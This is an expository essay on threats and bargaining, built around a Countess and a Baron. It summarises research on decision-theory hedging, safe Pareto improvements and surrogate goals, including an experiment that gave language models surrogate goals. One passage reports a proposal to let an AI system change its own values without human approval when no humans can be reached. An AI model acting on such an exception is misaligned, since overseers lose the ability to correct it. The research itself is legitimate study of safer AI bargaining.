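A Countess who is 80 percent confident in FDT therefore always pays, and a Baron who understands her collects 10 each time. He can also choose how much to demand. For a demand of *d*, she refuses only if *c* is above 1 − *d*/100. If he demands 1, she pays unless she is more than 99 percent confident in FDT.

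Hedging between CDT and FDT can lead her to randomise if she counts rolling a die among her options. Under CDT, a policy of paying 90 percent of the time has an expected loss of 19 once she has received a threat. Under FDT she loses nothing, because the Baron would not have threatened her. Always paying loses her 10 under either theory. She should therefore prefer the die to always paying if 19(1 − *c*) is below 10, where *c* is her credence in FDT. This holds for any credence above about 47 percent. But she is still choosing a definite policy, and it deters the Baron only if he knows about it.

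Concern for other people can change which theory an uncertain agent should follow. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) consider altruistic agents whose choices are correlated with those of many similar agents elsewhere. These correlations raise the stakes according to EDT but not CDT, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the others' choices. They conclude that an altruist should typically follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. They add that the argument also works for FDT, which matters here because an EDT Countess pays once she has received the letter.

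Suppose an altruistic Countess has 10 percent credence in FDT, and *N* Countesses run the same procedure, each facing a Baron who reads her perfectly. By FDT, a policy of refusal saves them 10*N* in total. By CDT, paying saves only the 90 she would lose herself. She should refuse if 0.1 × 10*N* is greater than 0.9 × 90, that is, if *N* is above 81. A selfish Countess with the same credences would pay.

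To compare stakes in this way, she has to measure value on the same scale under both theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this is reasonable, because the theories differ in how they calculate expected value, not in how good they take each outcome to be. They find it harder to answer the objection that hedging leads to a regress, since an agent that is uncertain between decision theories may also be uncertain about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. A rival view is that an agent should follow whichever theory it finds most probable. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether agents ought to hedge at all, though they report a study in which people's choices in Newcomb's problem shifted with the stakes, as would be expected if people hedge.

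### Refusing together

A Baron who can't tell Countesses apart fares the same whether each Countess refuses one threat in ten or one Countess in ten refuses every threat. In both cases, 90 percent of threats succeed, and he loses an average of 1 per threat. He loses on average whenever the chance of refusal, averaged across Countesses, is above 1/11.

This explains why small departures fail. If half the Countesses always pay, the others can end the threats by paying less than about 82 percent of the time. If 90 percent always pay, the rest must pay less than 1 time in 11 to end them. If 95 percent always pay, the rest can't end the threats even by refusing every time.

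Randomising spreads the losses from refusal across all the Countesses. If 100 Countesses in a town of 1,000 agree to refuse every threat, each of them loses an extra 90 per round until the Barons stop threatening, and then saves 10 per round. It therefore takes nine peaceful rounds to make up for each round of refusal. If all 1,000 refuse one threat in ten, each loses an extra 9 per round on average, which one peaceful round makes up for. Some will be unlucky and lose far more, but nobody has to volunteer for a certain loss.

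The Countesses can avoid even this loss if the Barons find out about the agreement before making their next threats. Each Countess could sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed. This kind of conditional commitment suits them because they all want the same outcome and only need to coordinate.

A public list could be dangerous while it is still too short, because the Barons might punish the first signatories to discourage others from signing, like the prosecutors in *Blackmail, continued*. The Countesses could reduce this risk by keeping the names secret until the pledge takes effect.

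The Countesses also have to keep the agreement going once the threats stop. When a mistaken threat arrives, a Countess who always refuses loses 90 more than one who always pays, but a Countess who pays 90 percent of the time loses only 9 more. The incentive to give up randomising is therefore a tenth as strong as the incentive to give up always refusing. But randomising leaves less room for defections. If the rest randomise, threats become profitable again once more than 1 in 11 Countesses always pay, compared with more than 10 in 11 if the rest always refuse.

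In the replicator dynamic, the slower decline has the larger effect. If 1 percent of Countesses in the starting population always pay, peace lasts about three times as long when the rest randomise as when they always refuse.

### Testing beliefs

Agents need to coordinate to end threats that persist because they are profitable, but a single experiment may be enough to end threats that persist only because of a false belief. In the earlier example, the Countess is 90 percent sure that the Baron is serious when he is in fact bluffing, so she would rather pay him 50 over the years than risk an expected loss of 90 by refusing.

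Now suppose 19 other Countesses are in the same position, and either all their Barons are bluffing or none are. A Countess who refuses to pay expects to lose 40 more than if she paid, but she has a 10 percent chance of discovering the bluff and saving the others a total of 950. Her refusal is therefore worth 95 to them on average, more than twice her expected loss. Refusing benefits the group on average if there are more than eight others, although no Countess would do it on her own. They could agree to compensate whoever refuses, and choose the Countess with the least damaging secret.

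The test is useful only if the others believe the result and it applies to them. A Baron who realises he is part of an experiment may try to protect all the Barons' income by carrying out a threat he would otherwise have dropped. The group would then wrongly conclude that ordinary threats are serious.

A Countess who randomises runs such experiments without planning to, since she refuses every Baron sooner or later. But experimenting can harm targets. In the town where a false belief that Barons break their promises prevents threats, an experimental payment would bring the threats back.

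### How far to trust a belief about an opponent

An agent that can't test its belief still has to decide how much to rely on it. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that don't know how accurate their belief about an opponent's type, meaning the way it behaves, is. It compares two losses, each measured against the best possible response to the opponent's true behaviour. The missed opportunity is the largest loss the agent can suffer when its belief is correct, and the risk is the largest when its belief may be wrong.

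The first example is matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The first player could choose at random, which is safe whatever the opponent does, or play the best response to its prediction. If it puts weight *λ* on the best response and 1 − *λ* on the safe strategy, its missed opportunity is 1 − *λ* and its risk is 1 + *λ*.

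If the player ignores the prediction, the amount it can miss and the amount it risks losing are both 1. If it trusts the prediction completely, it misses nothing when the prediction is correct but risks losing 2. Li and colleagues prove that any strategy that misses at most 1 − *λ* must risk at least 1 + *λ*, so no strategy can improve on this trade-off. Randomising lets the player choose a point between the two extremes, but a wrong belief can still cause a loss.

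They find the same trade-off, scaled to the size of the payoffs, in a broader class of fair games where the opponent might do anything. For games that unfold over time, their upper and lower limits differ by constant factors. They also use records of real elephant movements to simulate a defender protecting elephants from six types of poacher, and measure how the defender's results change as it relies more on its beliefs.

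The trade-off is much steeper for the Baron than in matching pennies. Suppose he believes that the Countess will pay, and threatens her with probability *λ*. If he is right, he gains 10(1 − *λ*) less than if he always threatened her. If she always refuses, he loses 100*λ* compared with keeping quiet. So each extra 1 he hopes to gain by trusting his belief adds 10 to his loss if he is wrong.

The Baron minimises the larger of the two losses by threatening her 1 time in 11, which limits it to about 9.1. If he never threatens her, the most he can miss out on is 10. So if he has no idea how reliable his model is, he gains very little by threatening her occasionally rather than never.

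## What can limit the harm when a mistaken threat is made anyway?

If a target refuses to give in, a threatener who has committed to a threat must carry it out, which hurts them both. A surrogate goal is meant to prevent the harm to the target without changing anything else. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the idea with an AI agent that makes decisions for Bob. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements, so Alice can threaten to burn the money instead.

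Each threat would cost Alice $100 to carry out, and Bob's agent is equally likely to give in to either one, so her bargaining position is unchanged. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

The Countess could do the same by leaving her affairs to a steward who would hate seeing the Baron throw 100 of his own money into the river as much as seeing her exposed. If the steward refuses 1 threat in 20, her average loss per threat falls from 14.5 to 9.5. The Baron still expects to gain 4.5 per threat and still needs to be 91 percent sure of payment before he threatens her, because a refusal costs him 100 either way.

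The Countess needs a steward who really cares about the river, or some other way to bind herself to act as if she did. If she only announced that she cared, she would have no reason to pay if the Baron then made a threat about the river. He would know this and threaten to expose her instead.

Threateners have no reason to resist a surrogate goal because, unlike a refusal policy, it doesn't cost them money. With a surrogate goal, Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely Alice is to threaten him, which he would have to do if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

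### Giving language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can hold such a goal. They had GPT-4 write scenarios, corrected them by hand and kept 101. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount. Each scenario also has a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money baking pineapple pizzas.

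The model had to choose whether to give in, and the researchers sampled its answer 20 times per scenario. A method succeeded if the model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** the instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones.
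- **Three steps:** one prompt asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, another asks the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten version.
- **Three steps with fine-tuned translation:** the same, but with a model trained to do the rewriting.

The three steps take place in separate conversations, so the responding model isn't told that the original threat was harmless. If it were, it might be less likely to give in.

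The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning was best at making responses to surrogate threats match responses to ordinary ones. The three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across models, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method caused no measurable change in responses to ordinary threats, but prompting altered them.

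A surrogate goal should affect only how an agent responds to threats. For example, Bob doesn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. Researchers tested for such side effects in 1,216 further scenarios, where the model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed the model's choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points, and fine-tuning by about 9. With prompting, the change exceeded 10 points when the model couldn't reason before answering.

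Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on standard tests of ability, mainly because it refused to answer more often, but GPT-4's scores did not drop. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method overall.

The instructions partly shaped the models' original behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made a match trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to ordinary ones, so the researchers told them not to give in to pointless ones. More importantly, the experiment tested only targets. No threatener had to notice the surrogate goal, believe in it or choose which threat to make, so the results don't show that a surrogate goal would redirect threats.

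### Improvements that don't depend on who would have won

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained before. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define it for players who send representatives to play for them. Let *Γ* be the original game, **u** the players' payoffs and *Π*(*Γ*) the outcome when the representatives play it. The players can instead tell their representatives to play another game, *Γ*ˢ, which uses only some of the original actions and may give the representatives different payoffs. *Γ*ˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on *Γ* if

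**u**(*Π*(*Γ*ˢ)) ≥ **u**(*Π*(*Γ*)) with certainty.

The inequality must hold for every player, measured by the original payoffs.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand the desert or give way, and can do either with or without an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is always better, and both do so. If both also demand the desert, they fight.

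Now suppose they agree to raise no armies, but pay their representatives as if clashing demands still led to war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Original game | New game, for the countries | New game, for the representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | (−3, −3) | (1, 1) | (−3, −3) |
| Only Aliceland demands | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Only Bobbesia demands | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
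| Neither demands | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Whatever they choose, neither country is worse off, and both gain 4 when their demands clash. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, their demands clash in one game out of 16 on average, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities to see that the change is safe. But the agreement has to be conditional, so that a country raises an army if the other hasn't given its representative the matching instructions.

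The argument assumes that representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions doesn't affect how they play. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption could fail if names matter, for example if people find it easier to demand something when no army is involved.

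*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to an outsider, such as a friend of both players, who must choose which of two games they play.

### Renegotiating a clash

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) consider players whose beliefs about each other may be wrong and who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their employers. The first assistant's employer gets 3 from an early slot and 1 from a late one, while the second's gets 1 from the early slot and 3 from the late one. A third slot gives each employer 1, and both get nothing if the assistants fail to agree. If each assistant is confident that the other will give way, each insists on its employer's preferred slot and no meeting takes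 place.

A renegotiation program adds a step to whatever program the player would otherwise have used:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, play as originally planned.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both played as planned.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement on it, play the improvement. Otherwise play as planned.

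Here both programs might name the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one. The main assumption is that each player is sure the other won't treat it more harshly for being willing to renegotiate.

The players might still name different improvements and so recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by showing that players have no reason to refuse a minimum payoff equal to the lowest each could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each player. In the other example, it is 0 for the Baron and −10 for the Countess. They could get these payoffs after a refused threat if he kept silent and she gave 10 to charity.

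### Token games

Changing a representative's goals helps only if the other side can see that the change is real. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for commitments that outsiders can check afterwards from the players' actions, so that a court could enforce them. In one method, called a token game, the players write down their choices, reveal them at the same time, and then do what they had agreed to do for that combination of choices.

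In one example, melting ice has opened a seaway, and two countries dispute part of it. Each can claim the disputed part by sending a navy or by making an announcement. Either country could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but it would always do better by announcing a claim to the disputed part.

| | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | (2, 2) | (3.2, 3.2) |
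| Only the first sends its navy | (5, 0) | (5, 2) |
| Only the second sends its navy | (0, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Both send navies | (−10, −10) | (−4, −4) |

Each payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last row, but this must be a slip, since the formula gives −4.) The countries produce the new payoffs by drawing lots between outcomes of the original game. To get (5, 2), for example, they use an outcome worth (8, −1) with probability 2/3 and one worth (−1, 8) with probability 1/3. Both outcomes involve claims to the whole seaway, which neither country would make without the agreement.

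If each country expects to be the only one to send its navy, each expects a payoff of 5. An ordinary compromise might then be impossible, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. At least one of them is wrong, but both can still accept the token game because it improves on every outcome that either thinks possible.

Such improvements don't always exist. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Plain token games offered a safe improvement in 9 percent of them. This rose to 11 percent if players could also agree to destroy some of their own payoff, and to 46 percent if they could agree to pay each other. Changing the representatives' payoffs, as in the desert example, worked in 6 percent. In a third of all games, token games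 with payments could help only one of the players. Because the games were random, these figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often a method would work in real disputes.

Their results imply that token games can't help the Baron and the Countess, even with payments. To keep the players' choices the same, a token game must transform each player's payoffs by a linear formula, such as 0.6*v* + 2. Payment and silence both give the pair a total of 0, the most they can get, so changing either outcome would leave one of them worse off. Both outcomes must therefore stay as they are. A linear formula that leaves two of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so each still loses 100 in a clash.

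An outside bettor could help a little. The Baron and the Countess could agree that, if she refuses a threat, he will keep silent and each of them will pay the bettor 100. A bettor who puts the chance of this at 1 percent would pay up to 2 in advance for the promise, and they could split that payment. Each would still lose 100 in a clash, but the money would go to the bettor and her secret would be safe.

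A surrogate goal can do more for the Countess because it changes what her steward wants. Her loss in a clash can fall from 100 to 0 without affecting how he responds to the threat.

### What the threatener has to know

A renegotiation program or a token game makes a clash less harmful, whatever error led to it. Either one works even if the Baron is wrong about the Countess's motives and her decision procedure, as long as he knows that she has joined the arrangement. A surrogate goal requires more of him, because he must choose to threaten the river instead of her reputation.

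If he never learns of the goal, he threatens to expose her as before. She is then no worse off than she would be without the surrogate goal, as long as her steward responds to ordinary threats as he always did. But the steward might try to steer Barons towards the river by giving in to threats of exposure less often. If he paid 85 percent of the time instead of 95, she would lose an average of 23.5 instead of 14.5 each time a Baron who hadn't noticed the surrogate goal threatened her.

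The Baron may also know about the goal but doubt that it is real. Suppose he is 90 percent sure it is real and thinks that a steward who was only pretending would never pay to save money from the river. If a steward who really had the goal would pay 95 percent of the time, the Baron expects to gain 4.5 by threatening exposure and to lose about 6 by threatening to throw away 100, so he threatens exposure.

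*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) suggests compensating threateners for this risk by having the target respond to a cheap surrogate threat as it would to a more expensive ordinary one. Here, the steward would have to take the loss of 27 in the river as seriously as exposure. If the Baron were less than 47 percent sure that the goal was real, no discount would be large enough.

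The discount also attracts new threats. Without it, a Baron who thought the steward was 85 percent likely to pay to prevent exposure would not have made a threat, because he needed 91 percent. With only 27 at stake, he needs about 81 percent, even allowing for his doubts about the surrogate goal. So the worse Barons are at recognising a genuine surrogate goal, the more the Countess has to offer them, and the more threats she receives.

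Oesterheld said on the podcast AXRP that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI systems than for humans, because people can give an AI any goals and change its source code. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that if agents can verify each other's decision algorithms, aggressive commitments may also become more credible, and so more attractive.

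### Whether cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

Agents who expect a remedy to soften any conflict may demand more, just as people who have insurance may take more risks. Suppose the Baron knows that if the Countess refuses, he can keep silent while she gives 10 to charity. He then can't lose anything by threatening her, so he does it whenever there is any chance that she will pay. A Countess who refuses on principle loses 10 as a result, whereas she would not have been threatened without the fallback.

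The steward's surrogate goal doesn't have this effect if the Baron must still risk 100. The risk to himself deters him, so a remedy that spares only the target leaves him as cautious as before.

DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that an agent might impose before joining such an arrangement. One is participation independence, which requires the other side to make the same demands as it would if the agent hadn't joined. For example, a Baron who would leave a refuser alone if she didn't join must also leave her alone if she does.

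Foreknowledge independence requires that an agent who doesn't join the arrangement face the same demands as if the other side had known in advance that it wouldn't join. Suppose the Baron would normally ask for 10, but he expects most Countesses to join and so asks everyone for 50. He asks the same of each Countess whether or not she has joined, which satisfies participation independence. But he would have asked a Countess who hasn't joined for only 10 if he had known in advance that she wouldn't, so he violates foreknowledge independence. Countesses outside the arrangement are now more likely to refuse him, and the arrangement doesn't reduce the harm when they do.

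It is unclear whether agents need the stricter condition. Both conditions depend on what someone would have done in other circumstances, which is hard to verify. In the framework of DiGiovanni and colleagues, programs can check this by reading each other's code. With surrogate goals, it may be enough to adopt the goal first and let the agent that holds it make all later bargaining decisions. A steward who truly cares about the river has no reason to become reckless. But if the Countess chooses her bargaining policy after deciding to hire him, she knows a clash won't hurt her and may tell him to refuse more often.

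The order of decisions therefore matters, and early decisions could rule out the remedy. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war wiped out humanity, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. It also includes a plan to collect such scenarios and turn them into a checklist for developers.

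DiGiovanni also describes weaknesses in the existing proofs. Agents may base their demands on crude facts about each other, such as whether the other uses these remedies, because responding to finer details could make them exploitable. An agent that doesn't use the remedies might then bargain harder against those that do, although the proofs assume it won't. One of the published algorithms also needs a further condition, because it offers the guaranteed minimum even to agents that have become more aggressive.

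### Correcting the model in time

If the Countess could correct the Baron's model, he wouldn't make the mistaken threat. But proof can backfire, because when Countesses whose husbands already know show their letters, the Baron learns that all the others are vulnerable.

A Countess could avoid this by showing her letter only if the Baron first commits to treating Countesses without letters as he would have if nobody had shown him one. Suppose 1 Countess in 20 has a letter and would lose only 5 from exposure, while the rest would lose 100. Without disclosure, he threatens them all and gains 4.5 on average. With conditional disclosure, he spares those with letters, who each save 5. The others still pay 10, and his average gain rises to 9.5. If 1 in 10 had letters, he would have threatened nobody without disclosure, so his commitment would prevent him from threatening anyone after seeing a letter.

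This can fail because only the Baron knows what he would have done. If he would have threatened nobody, he can claim he would have threatened everyone, and use the letters to find out who will pay. A Countess may also be unwilling to show a letter that proves the affair, especially to a Baron who has heard only a rumour.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld analyse a related arrangement in which all players can credibly reveal what they would have done and agree in advance how to act on it. They show that a safe improvement then exists whenever the players might otherwise reach a wasteful outcome. For instance, the Baron and the Countess could each give a notary a sealed plan, and the notary could impose a milder outcome if the plans clashed. But if the Baron expects the notary to prevent the worst, he may write down a threat he would never have made without the notary.

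A delay before commitments become binding would give both sides time to notice a clash. Suppose a public registry accepts commitments but makes them binding only after a week. The Baron registers his threat on Monday, and the Countess, who hasn't heard about it, registers her refusal on Tuesday. Both would lose 100 if their commitments were binding immediately, but the delay gives him time to learn of her refusal and withdraw the threat.

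If the Baron doesn't withdraw his threat, the registry needs a rule for who gives way. It could let whoever registered later make her final decision depend on the earlier registrant's. The Countess could then file an instruction to cancel her refusal if the Baron keeps his threat, and she would lose 10 instead of 100. Final decisions would have to stay secret until the deadline, because otherwise agents would race to prove their decisions early and avoid the delay. The registry could discourage this by letting anyone who learned of a decision early cancel the commitment.

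The rule still rewards whoever registers first, so it leaves one race at the start. It also lets the Countess give way but doesn't make her. She might keep her refusal in place to build a reputation, hoping that the Baron will back down. DiGiovanni notes a similar problem with commitments that an agent revokes if they clash with another's. Others may exploit such an agent by making high demands, so it may prefer a commitment that it can't revoke.

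The delay also works only if agents can't easily bind themselves elsewhere. The Baron could leave his letter with the newspaper editor instead of using the registry, or publicly instruct a trusted agent to file his final decision. Participants could agree to punish anyone who did this, but punishing burdens the punisher, so each would rather leave it to the others.
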